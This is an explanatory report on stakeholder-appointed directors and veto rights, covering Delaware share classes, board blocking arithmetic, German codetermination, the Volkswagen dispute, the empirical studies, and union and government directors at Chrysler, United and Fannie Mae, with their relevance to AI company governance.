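# Stakeholder-appointed directors and veto rights over corporate decisions: precedents and their use in AI companies

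## How boards, share classes and vetoes work

A company's board of directors has final authority over how the company operates. Shareholders ordinarily elect all the directors, but in some companies employees, a government, a trust or a foundation may choose some of them or block certain decisions. A company's stakeholders are the people its decisions materially affect, and a stakeholder director is a board member chosen by a group other than the ordinary shareholders. A veto right is the legal power to stop a decision by withholding consent. German employees have long elected part of the boards of large companies, and several European governments kept vetoes over firms they privatised. More recently, the AI developer Anthropic gave an independent trust the power to elect most of the company's directors.

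### What a board decides, and for whom

Delaware law matters most for American AI companies, since Anthropic, like most large US companies, is incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the state's company law, describes the core of the job as setting long-term plans and strategy and hiring and firing executives. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, add annual budgets, large acquisitions and policies for managing risk to the board's responsibilities. A few major transactions also need the shareholders' consent.

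Executives decide almost everything else. An AI company's board can therefore appoint the chief executive and approve the budget for the next data centre without voting on whether to release a model. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

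Companies in some countries have two boards. A supervisory board, which often includes employee representatives, appoints and oversees a management board of executives. American companies have a single board.

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, by default each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win the seats. A shareholder with 51% of the votes can therefore fill every seat, and can usually dismiss a director without giving a reason. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic noted when explaining why it wanted a different structure.

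Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which in Delaware consists of loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for personal gain, and care means looking critically at the material information before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally let a decision stand even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. Directors therefore have considerable freedom to turn down a profitable but dangerous project if they can honestly connect the refusal to the good of the company. They have more freedom still in a public benefit corporation (PBC), the form used by Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, because they must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

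The duty also limits what stakeholder directors can do for the people who chose them. The OECD principles warn against a board that acts as "an assembly of individual representatives", and they hold employee directors to the same duties as other directors. A union-appointed director can tell the board what workers know and worry about, but cannot vote a certain way just because the union says to.

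### How a charter creates unequal shares

By default, each share carries one vote. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock*, a company's charter, its founding document, may create classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. The charter may also give one class the exclusive right to elect certain directors.

Suppose a company has 100 million common shares and a board of twelve. Its charter creates one extra share that pays no dividend but carries the right to elect four directors, and the founders give that share to a trust. The trust now fills a third of the board with no money at stake, and the common shareholders cannot remove its four directors without cause, however large their majority. A charter can also make the rights of a class depend on outside events, including a finding by another person or body, if it states how those events affect the rights.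 For example, the trust could gain the right to elect a fifth director once an independent laboratory finds that the company's models have crossed a stated danger threshold.

Venture investors routinely use these tools. Under NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, the American venture capital association's model charter, the investors' preferred shares elect some directors, the common shares elect others, and all the shares together elect the rest. If a class leaves one of its seats unfilled, the seat stays empty. The model also bars the company from a list of acts unless the investors consent. Lawyers call these clauses protective provisions, and optional wording makes any listed act void from the start if it is done without consent. Reed Smith's *Why do VCs need protective provisions anyway* (2016), a law firm's guide, counts them among the best ways for an investor to limit risk, and gives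 issuing new shares as a typical act that needs consent. Minority vetoes are thus common in American companies, but it is much rarer to give one to somebody who has not invested.

The drafter also has to decide whether to give the veto to the holders of the shares or to the directors they elect. NVCA's drafting notes point out that an investor's director owes duties to the corporation and all its shareholders. A minority shareholder who withholds consent is ordinarily freer than a director to follow its own interest or, if it is a trust, its purpose.

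### Notice, consultation, appointment and veto

Discussions of stakeholder power often confuse four different rights. When an AI company plans to release a new model, an outside body with a right to notice learns of the plan beforehand. A body with a right to consultation can also give an opinion and expect an answer. A body with an appointment right has already chosen some of the directors, who will vote on the release if the matter reaches the board. If the body has a veto right, the company cannot release the model without the body's consent.

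European employment law distinguishes most precisely between the weaker rights, information and consultation. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) defines information as data that the employer gives employees' representatives to examine, and consultation as dialogue and an exchange of views. The representatives can demand a meeting and a reasoned response. Where a decision would substantially change the organisation of work, the two sides must talk with a view to agreement, though they need not reach one. *Council Directive 2001/86/EC* (2001), which covers companies formed under EU rather than national law, says the employees' opinion "may be taken into account". It uses a separate term, "participation", for the right to elect or appoint some board members, or to recommend or oppose candidates.

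The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025), on works councils in multinational companies, is stricter about timing. Management still makes the decision, but employees' representatives must be able to give their opinion first. If they do so within a reasonable time, they must also get a written, reasoned reply before the decision is made. Member states must apply these rules from January 2029.

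The name of a right is a poor guide to what it allows. In a venture charter, "protective provisions" are vetoes, but Anthropic's 2023 description of its trust used the phrase for a right to receive notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who designed the arrangement, also describes advance notice.

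The right to appoint directors gives a stakeholder influence over every matter that comes before the board, including ones nobody foresaw. But those directors must use their own judgment, and the other directors may outvote them. A veto holder can block a decision without anyone else's support, but only if that decision is on the list. The holder also can't use a veto to compel action, so it could stop the June release but could not order the company to spend more on security.

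### The blocking number

How much a group of seats is worth depends on the voting rule. Take a board of *n* directors on which a proposal needs *q* votes in favour. If *b* directors refuse to support it, at most *n* − *b* votes remain, and the proposal fails whenever *n* − *b* is smaller than *q*. The smallest *b* that achieves this is the blocking number:

blocking number = *n* − *q* + 1

On a board of twelve, a simple majority is seven votes, so six directors (12 − 7 + 1) can block a proposal. If the charter requires a three-quarters majority, a proposal needs nine votes, so four directors (12 − 9 + 1) can block it.

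| Votes needed on a board of 12 | Directors who can block |
|---|---|
| 7 (simple majority) | 6 |
| 8 (two-thirds) | 5 |
| 9 (three-quarters) | 4 |
| 12 (unanimity) | 1 |

If stakeholders appoint four of the twelve directors, the other eight can still pass any proposal under majority rule, which requires seven votes. The four can read the board papers, argue and try to persuade the others, but they need two more directors to join them to block a proposal. Under the three-quarters rule, a proposal needs nine votes, so the four can block it on their own. A two-thirds rule would not give them a veto, even though they hold a third of the seats, because the other eight directors can supply the eight votes required.

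The formula treats *q* as a fixed number of votes, but the default in the Delaware Code is a majority of the directors present, provided more than half the board attends. If only seven directors attend, four votes pass a proposal, so four stakeholder directors could pass one that they would lose at a full meeting. If the charter instead requires nine votes, absences make blocking easier. With two directors absent, any two of the remaining ten can defeat a proposal.

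Enlarging the board can also remove a veto that depends on holding a certain number of seats. Unless the charter fixes the size of the board, the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set it or provide a method for setting it. If the company enlarged its board from twelve to sixteen, a three-quarters majority would require twelve votes and blocking it would require five, so the four stakeholder directors would lose their veto even though they kept their seats.

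A charter can also strengthen stakeholder directors' power to block decisions. Delaware permits a charter to give some directors more than one vote. Four stakeholder directors with two votes each would hold eight of the board's sixteen votes, enough to block under a simple majority. Alternatively, the charter can require that the votes in favour include those of particular directors, so that one stakeholder seat is enough to block. Optional wording in NVCA's model does this for the investors' directors.

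### Why people propose these devices for AI companies

A company that trains or releases a dangerous AI model may harm people who never bought its product and have no vote on either decision. Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over terms, while the public has no contract with the company and so no way to charge for the harm it causes them. Economists call such harm an externality. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, from national security risks to economic disruption and threats to humanity itself, and that the law had not yet adapted. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors weigh these harms but does not make them answerable to the public.

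This argument is more persuasive about the gap than about how to fill it. It would support regulation at least as well as changing the board, and it does not show that any particular appointees would speak for the public. Anthropic's own board chose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Extra checks may also slow a company down. Anthropic phased in its trust's powers partly because it supposed that young companies often work best with streamlined governance and few stakeholders.

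### Five questions to ask of every design

1. Who appoints? The answer should cover who can remove a director, who fills a vacancy and who picked the first holders of the power.

2. What can the holder block? A decision that needs consent beyond the ordinary board majority is a reserved decision. A list of them is worth little if the company can reach the same result by another route, which is why NVCA's clause covers acts done "directly or indirectly", including by merger or by amendment of the charter.

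3. What information does the holder get, and when? Even ordinary outside directors, the OECD notes, typically see less than the company's managers do. The European Union's 2025 directive requires information early enough for an in-depth assessment, but national law can let managers withhold anything that would seriously harm the business, provided they give reasons.

4. Who can enforce the right? If the right is in the charter, its holder can argue that an act in breach of it is void. If it is only in a contract, the holder may have no more than a claim for breach. Money matters too. A European Commission review in 2018 found that penalties for ignoring works councils were often too weak to deter. The 2025 directive therefore calls for fines that take account of a company's turnover, and for arrangements to keep legal costs from shutting councils out of court.

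5. Who can override it? An override is a procedure by which others can set a veto aside or abolish the body that holds it. Under the 2023 terms that Anthropic described, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. How much protection that leaves depends on the size of the supermajority and on who owns the shares.

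## Employee-elected directors in Germany and the Nordic countries

Codetermination is a legal system in which employees elect part of a company's board. Germany adopted its present version after the Second World War and most Nordic countries followed in the 1970s, so these countries have decades of experience with directors whom shareholders did not choose. German employees elect members of the supervisory board, and many also elect a works council, a separate body that negotiates with managers about working hours, leave and dismissals at a single site. Works councils cover about 40% of German workers, according to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026).

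### The German rules

The oldest of the German laws is also the most favorable to employees. In 1951, after unions threatened to strike, the West German parliament gave workers in coal, iron and steel half the seats on their companies' supervisory boards. The law applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees, according to the English text that German History in Documents and Images published as *Co-Determination Law* (1951). A standard board under this law has eleven members. Shareholders and employees have five each, and together they propose a neutral eleventh, who needs the support of at least three members from each side. If the two sides split five to five, the neutral member decides. The coal and steel industries have since shrunk, and only about 30 companies still fall under the law.

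In other industries, a 1952 law gave employees only a third of the board seats. The 2004 law that replaced it covers companies with more than 500 and up to 2,000 employees. All employees aged 18 or over may vote in a direct and secret ballot (worker-participation.eu, *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz*, English text, 2024). On a twelve-member board, they fill four seats, too few to block a proposal under majority rule.

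The unions kept asking for the coal and steel model, and in 1976 parliament gave them most of what they wanted. Employees now elect half the supervisory board in the roughly 640 companies with more than 2,000 employees. The board has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce. On a board of 20, the employees' ten members include three union nominees and one senior executive. According to the translation on worker-participation.eu, the law does not apply to companies with mainly political, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims, or to those that exist to inform and express opinions, such as newspapers.

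| Law | Companies covered | Employees' share of seats | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Half, leaving aside the neutral member | The neutral member decides |
| 2004 (replacing 1952) | More than 500 and up to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders' members win by two to one |
| 1976 | More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair has a second vote |

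### Why shareholders keep the last word

Holding half the seats gives the employees' members a veto for only one round of voting. Suppose the managers of a company with a 20-member board need the board's approval to sell a factory. If all ten shareholders' members vote for the sale and all ten employees' members vote against it, the sale fails because it needs eleven votes. Ten is the smallest number of members who can block it (20 − 11 + 1).

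The chair can then put the same question to a second vote. If that vote is also tied, the 1976 law gives the chair two votes, and the sale passes by eleven to ten. The chair's extra vote brings the total to 21, so blocking the sale takes eleven votes, one more than the employees have.

The outcome of a tied vote therefore depends on who the chair is. Under the law, the board first tries to elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, which requires support from both sides. If nobody gets that majority, the shareholders' members choose the chair on their own, so the employees' members cannot win the position if the shareholders' members unite against them. The employees' members then choose the deputy, who has no second vote.

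A similar process applies to appointing managers. A candidate first needs two-thirds of the board's votes. If the candidate falls short, a committee drawn from both sides has a month to suggest a compromise. After that, a simple majority is enough, and if the candidate still falls short, the chair again gets two votes. The employees can delay an appointment, and may get a more acceptable candidate by doing so, but they cannot block it. Companies and employers' associations challenged the law as a violation of property rights, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 1979, partly because shareholders kept this slight advantage.

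The casting vote does not help the shareholder side if its members are divided. If one of its ten members votes with the employees, the proposal loses by nine to eleven, so there is no tie to break. If that member abstains, it loses by nine to ten. To block a proposal, employees on a board of 20 need one ally, while employees on a one-third board of 12 need two. The employee side can also split, because the senior executive who holds one of its seats may side with management.

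### Approval lists and the appeal to shareholders

Under section 111(4) of the German Stock Corporation Act, a company cannot give its supervisory board management tasks, but certain kinds of transaction require the board's consent. Since 2002 every stock corporation has had to list these transactions in its articles of association or in a resolution of the supervisory board. The Act does not specify what the list must contain. It typically includes acquisitions above a certain price, large investments, large loans and site closures.

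The consent requirement is the German form of a reserved decision, but it is weaker than a veto in an American venture charter. A German company's managers can generally bind it to a contract without consent, and the other party keeps the deal. The managers can then be dismissed or sued for damages. The American model charter can void the act itself.

If the supervisory board refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to grant it instead, which requires at least three-quarters of the votes cast. The company's articles cannot raise or lower that threshold. Managers seldom try this, because they would be publicly defying the body that decides whether to renew their contracts. But since only shareholders vote on the request, they could override an employee veto that had survived the casting vote.

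The supervisory board can write the list by ordinary resolution, so it can also shorten it that way. A stakeholder who relies on such a list has to monitor its wording as well as the votes.

Employee members get good access to information. Managers must report regularly to the supervisory board on plans, profitability and the state of the business, and any member can demand a further report to the whole board. Members owe the company confidentiality, so they may not publish what they learn.

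### The Nordic versions

Nordic employees gain the right to board seats at much smaller companies than in Germany, and their seats are always a minority. In Sweden, unions can appoint two directors in companies with at least 25 employees, and three in some with more than 1,000. Danish employees can elect about a third of the board once the company has 35 employees. In Norway, employees can demand one director in companies with more than 30 employees, and a third of the board in those with more than 50. These directors sit on the company's main board, which gives instructions to the chief executive, so they are closer to business decisions than their German counterparts. Swedish law bars employee directors from board discussions of collective bargaining or strikes.

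Finland did not pass its law on employee representation until 1991. The law covers companies with at least 150 employees and lets each company negotiate with its employees over whether their representatives join the board or another management body. Jäger and Schoefer describe the result as information sharing and a softer kind of employee voice than in Germany.

### Volkswagen

Employee directors at Volkswagen have come close to holding a veto, because they usually have the ally on the shareholders' side that they need for a majority under the 1976 Codetermination Act. The state of Lower Saxony, where the company has its headquarters, owns 20% of the voting shares, and the company's articles let it appoint two supervisory board members as long as it holds at least 15%. Those two sit on the shareholders' side, but the state premier needs votes in factory towns and often agrees with the unions.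 Together with the ten employee members, they have twelve of the 20 votes, so there is no tie for the chair's second vote to break.

The Volkswagen Act, which dates from the company's privatisation in 1960, also requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or relocating a production site. On a board of 20 that means 14 votes, so any seven members can block a proposal, and the ten employee members can do so without Lower Saxony. The Act does not mention plant closures, so the employees need the state's two votes to stop one unless it amounts to moving production elsewhere.

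The Act also raises the majority required for major shareholder resolutions from the usual three-quarters to more than four-fifths, so Lower Saxony's 20% of the votes is just enough to block them.

The European Commission, which was then challenging golden shares across Europe, took Germany to court over the Act. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that parts of it restricted the free movement of capital. One was the right of the federal and state governments to appoint two supervisory board members each. The other was the combination of a cap, which limited each shareholder to 20% of the votes however many shares it owned, and a four-fifths majority rule, which let a 20% holding block major resolutions. Germany repealed the appointment right and the voting cap but kept the four-fifths rule. The Commission sued again and asked for fines. In 2013 the court dismissed the case because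 its earlier judgment had ruled against the four-fifths rule only in combination with the cap. The Commission had not challenged the two-thirds rule for plants. Lower Saxony has its two seats today because the company's articles grant them.

The present dispute began in September 2024, when managers cancelled a job guarantee dating from the 1990s and said they could no longer rule out closing German plants. Much of what followed took place outside the boardroom. The union, IG Metall, called short strikes, and in December the two sides reached a collective agreement. EMobility+'s *Volkswagen AG Unveils 'Zukunft Volkswagen' Agreement* (2024) put the savings at €1.5 billion. The agreement avoided immediate closures of the large plants, though car production at the small Dresden site was to end. The group was to cut 50,000 German jobs by 2030, including 35,000 at the core Volkswagen brand, according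 to Rhein-Zeitung's *Eskalation verhindert*.

In the summer of 2026 the chief executive, Oliver Blume, proposed doubling the job cuts to 100,000. Press reports named the plants in Hanover, Emden, Zwickau and Neckarsulm as at risk. Blume expected the supervisory board to reject the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Volkswagen Fights Chinese Competition—and Its Own Board—in Battle to Survive*, and it reportedly did. One shareholder seat was vacant, so the employees and Lower Saxony had a majority of twelve to seven, according to cash.ch's *Bericht*. Volkswagen would not comment on how members had voted.

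Managers then looked for ways around the board and reportedly prepared to call an extraordinary shareholders' meeting if it refused again. Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, has about 53% of the votes and Qatar about 17%. If both had backed the plan, Lower Saxony had opposed it and nobody else had turned up, about 78% of the votes cast would have been in favour. That is enough for an appeal under section 111(4), which needs 75%, but less than the four-fifths required by the Volkswagen Act. Lawyers would have disputed which figure applied, and perhaps also whether a shareholder vote could replace a two-thirds board vote on moving a plant.

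Another idea was to move the core car brand and the components business into separate companies. The Volkswagen Act covers the parent company, so decisions taken in a subsidiary could have escaped its rules. *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that Lower Saxony's government publicly warned Volkswagen against undermining the Act and codetermination.

Neither plan went ahead. On 3 September 2026 the supervisory board unanimously approved a revised programme. The union and works council leaders said that the spin-offs were off the table and that no closure had been decided, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Volkswagen-Aufsichtsrat segnet Sanierungspaket ab* (2026). Compulsory redundancies remain ruled out until 2031, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *50 000 Jobs weg*. But the programme still cuts about 50,000 jobs on top of those agreed in 2024, the same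 doubling that the board had rejected in the summer. Süddeutsche Zeitung noted that the labour side's statement did not mention these cuts.

The four plants will stay open for now, but it is unclear for how long. Volkswagen Group's announcement, *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030*, says the company cannot currently secure competitive production for them beyond dates that range from 2031 to 2034. Managers must present a plan for all the European plants by the end of June 2027. The announcement also says the supervisory board will limit its approval rights to matters of material significance for the whole group, with thresholds in line with other large German companies. The employee members thus kept their votes but agreed to vote on fewer matters, which could prove the more lasting concession, depending on where the thresholds are set.

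Relations have worsened since. At the end of September Volkswagen cancelled ten collective agreements, though not the job guarantee, and in October it said it would cut 12,000 more jobs at its core brand, according to the timeline in inSüdthüringen's *Kriselnder Autobauer*. The company lost €5.82 billion after tax in the third quarter. In November it stopped a project to modernise the main factory in Wolfsburg. The works council called this a flagrant breach of the 2024 deal, and the council's head, Daniela Cavallo, replied that the planned 2027 move of petrol Golf production to Mexico would not happen without the project. dpa-AFX's *Golf-Produktion in Mexiko* reported the threat at the start of December. The union's obligation not to strike ends on 31 December 2026.

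Volkswagen is not typical of German codetermination. Few companies have a state government on the shareholders' side, and no other company has this statute. The case is still informative because the employees and the state had the votes to block a restructuring. They used that power to change its terms, then largely accepted its size. The employees could also threaten a strike, so it is unclear how much the board seats achieved on their own.

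### What the studies measured

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that workers with a say in control would consume the firm's assets and that investors would stop supplying capital. This prediction is hard to test because companies with employee directors differ from others in many ways, above all in size.

Until 1994, Germany's one-third rule covered stock corporations of almost any size. Parliament then exempted smaller ones incorporated after 10 August 1994, while older ones had to keep their employee members. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared corporations founded shortly before the cutoff with those founded shortly after it. To remove the effect of a company's age, they subtracted the same before-and-after difference among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

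They found no effect on wages. The estimate is close to zero and rules out a gain of more than about 4%, whereas studies of American unions typically find that members earn 10 to 20% more. Pay inequality within firms and labour's share of revenue did not change, and investment did not fall. According to a summary of the working paper, the long-term capital stock was 40 to 50% higher in firms with employees on their boards, but in 2026 Jäger and Schoefer reported only slightly higher capital intensity. The evidence that employee representation does not reduce investment is therefore stronger than the evidence that it greatly increases it.

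Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied the effects of Finland's 1991 law by comparing firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988, which the law would cover, with firms that had between 50 and 150, which it would not. Pay in both groups fell relative to the average worker's during the deep recession of the early 1990s, but it fell less in the larger firms. By 1997 the larger firms paid about 2% above the average, and the smaller firms paid no premium. The researchers found small gains in wages and larger gains in output per worker, with no sign of harm to investment or firm survival.

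*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and Vestad, 2020) found that employee directors in Norway made little or no difference to the level or steadiness of workers' earnings, after accounting for firm size and union membership. People who move to a firm with employee directors do earn more and have steadier earnings, but such firms tend to be larger and more unionised.

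An older German study, Gorton and Schmid's *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (2000), reached a much more negative conclusion. It compared large listed companies in which employees held half the board seats with others in which they held a third. The companies with equal boards traded at a 31% discount to the others.

Newer studies support the small estimates. France required employee directors in more of its large companies in the mid-2010s. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) reports results that Jäger and Schoefer describe as similar to those in Germany and Finland, although French labour relations are far more hostile. Jäger and Schoefer also report a study they conducted with Shakked Noy of ten major codetermination reforms in a sample of 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. It compared each reforming country with a weighted average of similar countries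 and found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity or growth. The margins of error are wide, so moderate effects in either direction remain possible.

### Why the designs disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. Research on the 1994 reform compares companies where employees elect a third of the board with companies where they elect none, mostly in firms with fewer than 500 employees. Gorton and Schmid compare half the seats with a third, in big listed companies. Both findings could be right if only the increase from a third to a half has an effect.

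They also measured different things. Employees who want to keep their jobs may use their seats to resist layoffs without ever raising wages, and that resistance would lower the share price. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) offers some support for this. It found that skilled workers in German firms with equal boards were protected against layoffs when their industry had a bad year, and that they accepted wages about 3.3% lower, in effect an insurance premium. Unskilled workers got no protection. Shareholders came out neither better nor worse off, which is hard to reconcile with a discount of 31%.

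The 1976 law applies only above 2,000 employees, so companies with equal boards are almost by definition bigger and older. Gorton and Schmid tried to adjust for such differences, but no reform imposed equal boards on some companies while exempting otherwise identical ones. The Norwegian result is a reason to distrust any difference that remains after the adjustment. The study of the 1994 reform has a better design, but Gorton and Schmid examined a question more relevant to vetoes.

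### Harmless, or powerless?

Small effects could mean that employee directors have real influence but use it in ways that do the company little harm, or that they have too little power to make a difference. A company considering such seats would draw opposite lessons from these two explanations.

The voting rules make the second explanation more likely for most of the evidence. Employee directors with a third of the seats cannot block a decision on their own under majority rule, and Nordic employee directors are also a minority. Jäger and Schoefer list weak formal authority first among their reasons for the small effects. They add that many European workplaces already consult staff informally, and that sectoral wage bargaining and labour law may already deal with the problems that board seats would address.

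Jäger and colleagues found that employee board seats in Germany had no larger effect on wages in industries where works councils are common or where there are high profits to share. This is some evidence against the idea that the seats do more when employees also have other sources of strength, as might be expected if weak authority were the only limit on them. We can infer little from it about seats with the power to block decisions, because none of the companies in the comparison had employee members with that power.

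Employee representatives in Finland had the least formal authority of any discussed here, yet output per worker rose. The most likely reason is that managers learned things from employees, and employees believed more of what managers told them. Board seats can help in this way even when the representatives have no power to block decisions.

Jäger and Schoefer report that firms do not cluster just below the size at which the rules begin, as they would if they were keen to avoid them. This could mean that employee-elected directors do firms no harm, or that they have too little power to matter. Some German companies do avoid the 1976 law by converting into a European company before they reach 2,000 employees. This form under EU law generally preserves whatever employee representation existed at the time of conversion. Tesla runs its factory near Berlin through a European company. The use of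 this route suggests that at least some owners see a disadvantage in giving employees half the seats.

There is fairly good evidence that giving employees a minority of board seats does little harm to companies or their investors, mainly because the other directors can outvote them. For employee directors who can block decisions, there is one disputed share-price study, some evidence of protection against layoffs, and the example of Volkswagen. Supporters of American bills for employee directors can fairly cite the evidence on minority seats against predictions of ruin, but it does not show that a veto would do little harm.

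These studies measured wages, investment, productivity and share prices, so they would not have detected a board's refusal to launch a dangerous product, which is the kind of decision that worries critics of AI companies. German employee directors answer to the workforce, so people who live near a factory or are harmed by its products have no vote in electing them. At Volkswagen, the employee directors fought hardest over plants and jobs.

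## Union and public directors in the United States and Britain

Unlike Germany, the United States and Britain have no general law that gives employees seats on company boards. American unions have won a few seats in exchange for wage cuts at companies short of money, and Congress has reserved seats for government appointees at companies it created or financed. Britain tried union directors in two state-owned industries in the 1960s and 1970s.

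### Chrysler

Chrysler was nearly bankrupt in 1979 when the United Auto Workers (UAW) accepted a contract worth $403 million less than those it had won from General Motors and Ford. In return, the union demanded a board seat for its president, Douglas Fraser. Shareholders elected him in May 1980 with more than 98% of the vote, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UAW's Fraser* (1980).

Fraser had one vote out of 20 and no veto. He held the seat because the chairman, Lee Iacocca, recommended him to the shareholders, so a later management could end the arrangement. In 1991 Chrysler shrank its board and dropped the union's seat.

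The seat did give Fraser access to the company's finances, which put him in a difficult position. He had already persuaded UAW members to accept concessions three times in fourteen months, according to the Reuther Library. In September 1982 union leaders recommended another contract, and the members rejected it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chrysler's missing board member* argued that the leaders had backed it because Fraser knew how precarious Chrysler still was. Fraser then stepped down from the board until the dispute was settled, so the company handled the subject he knew best without him on the board.

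Other union leaders were wary of the idea. Lane Kirkland, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, thought it wrong to treat a board seat as a substitute for collective bargaining.

### United Airlines

In July 1994 the shareholders of UAL Corporation, United's parent company, transferred 55% of the voting power to an employee share-ownership plan. Pilots, machinists and non-union staff paid for it with lower wages and benefits and new work rules, which the company valued at $4.9 billion. The flight attendants stayed out. UAL Corporation's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-4 Registration Statement* (1994) sets out the new twelve-member board:

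| Directors | Who chose them |
|---|---|
| 5 public directors (3 outsiders, 2 executives) | Ordinary shareholders |
| 4 independent directors | The independent directors themselves, from candidates approved by at least one union director |
| 1 pilots' director | The pilots' union |
| 1 machinists' director | The machinists' union |
| 1 salaried and management director | A committee of salaried staff made the nomination |

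Most decisions needed an ordinary majority. "Extraordinary matters" needed the approval of either nine of the twelve directors, including at least one of the two union directors, or three-quarters of the shares voted at a shareholders' meeting. These matters were mergers, dissolution, changes to the charter, buying another airline, entering a new line of business, issuing new shares and selling more than about $200 million of assets in a year.

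Neither union could therefore block a merger alone. If both union directors refused, the company could still ask the shareholders to approve it. If shareholders voted all their shares and the outside shareholders, with 45%, were all in favour, the merger would need another 30 percentage points, or just over half of the employees' 55%. Employees voted most of these shares confidentially, so they could overrule their own unions' directors.

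The list also had exceptions for emergencies. To avoid a default, the company could sell up to 10% of its fixed assets if nine directors agreed, including all four independents. The five public directors and four independents could therefore approve such a sale without any employee director. The company could use this exception only once in five years.

Other terms protected the outside shareholders. Only a labor committee without employee directors could approve union contracts on the board's behalf. Charter amendments, and mergers with a company controlled by United's employees or unions, also needed approval from either six directors who did not represent employees or the holders of a majority of the shares outside the plan.

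### How the unions used their position

The unions used their influence mainly to choose and remove executives. In 1998 John Edwardson, United's president and expected next chief executive, resigned after union leaders criticised his leadership style and what they saw as his readiness to cut wages and benefits (Los Angeles Times, *UAL Appoints New President*). The following year the labor side of the board rejected Louis Hughes, the next apparent successor, and supported James Goodwin (Los Angeles Times, *A Turbulent End to United CEO’s Tenure*). Under Goodwin, United cancelled thousands of flights during bitter disputes with its pilots and machinists. In October 2001 the machinists' union called for his removal, and the board replaced him four days later (CNNMoney, *UAL boss seeks sacrifices*, 2001).

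The 1994 terms gave the unions no veto over executive appointments, although FlightGlobal described their power as one. A new chief executive needed a recommendation from a six-member committee, on which the union directors had two votes, and then an ordinary board majority. The unions' influence probably depended on the four independent directors. The unions had picked the first four, and no new one could join without a union director's approval. The independent directors and the three employee directors together had seven of the board's twelve votes.

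United lost $2.1 billion in 2001. The new chief executive, Jack Creighton, sought large wage concessions but made little progress. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that some union officials were reluctant to agree to changes until the board had found a permanent successor. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002.

The veto was to last until the employees' stake fell below 20%, which the company in 1994 did not expect to happen before 2016. But the plan's trustee, State Street bank, began selling shares in September 2002 as bankruptcy approached, according to PLANSPONSOR's *United Seeks To Terminate ESOP* (2003). The stake fell below 20% on 7 March 2003. That ended the veto and the special method of choosing independent directors, without a vote by the employees or the board.

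The two union seats on United Airlines' board survived because each union holds a single special share that lets it elect a director, regardless of how much stock employees own. United reported that the pilots' union used its share to elect Captain Brian Noyes in May 2026.

Blaming the board seats for the bankruptcy would be unfair. The attacks of September 11 hurt the whole industry, and US Airways, which had no comparable system of employee control, filed four months before United. But the unions helped remove two leaders in three years, and the search for a third gave some officials a reason to delay concessions.

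### Government appointees at three companies

Congress lent the Union Pacific railroad money and gave it land in the 1860s. It also let the president appoint two of the railroad's directors, and raised the number to five in 1864. These directors could not own the company's shares and had to report to the Secretary of the Interior. They did not stop the railroad's leading shareholders from awarding inflated construction contracts to Crédit Mobilier, a company those shareholders owned. A House inquiry in 1873 found that one government director, Congressman James Brooks, had received Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House censured him.

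Congress tried again in 1962 with Comsat, a for-profit company it set up to run communications satellites. The president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies and the other shareholders initially elected six each. The law did not say whose interests the presidential directors should represent. In 1975 the White House nominated George Meany, then head of the AFL-CIO, and Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors (The White House, 1975). Comsat had no scandal like the railroad's, but it is hard to identify a decision that its presidential directors changed. The directors elected by the telephone and telegraph companies had a more obvious conflict of interest. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's former president, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that they abstained from discussing how Comsat should enter the domestic market,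 where their own companies had a stake.

At the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the US president appointed five of up to 18 directors for one-year terms. The law reserved at least three of the five seats for people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, industries that gain when Fannie Mae buys more mortgages. Fannie Mae's regulator, OFHEO (2006), found that employees had manipulated the company's accounts from 1998 to 2004 to trigger executive bonuses. It also found that the board had failed to inform itself sufficiently or act independently of its chairman, Franklin Raines. The president's appointees did not prevent the abuses, but OFHEO criticized the board as a whole, so we cannot tell whether they did better or worse than the other directors. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

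### Nader, Stone and their critics

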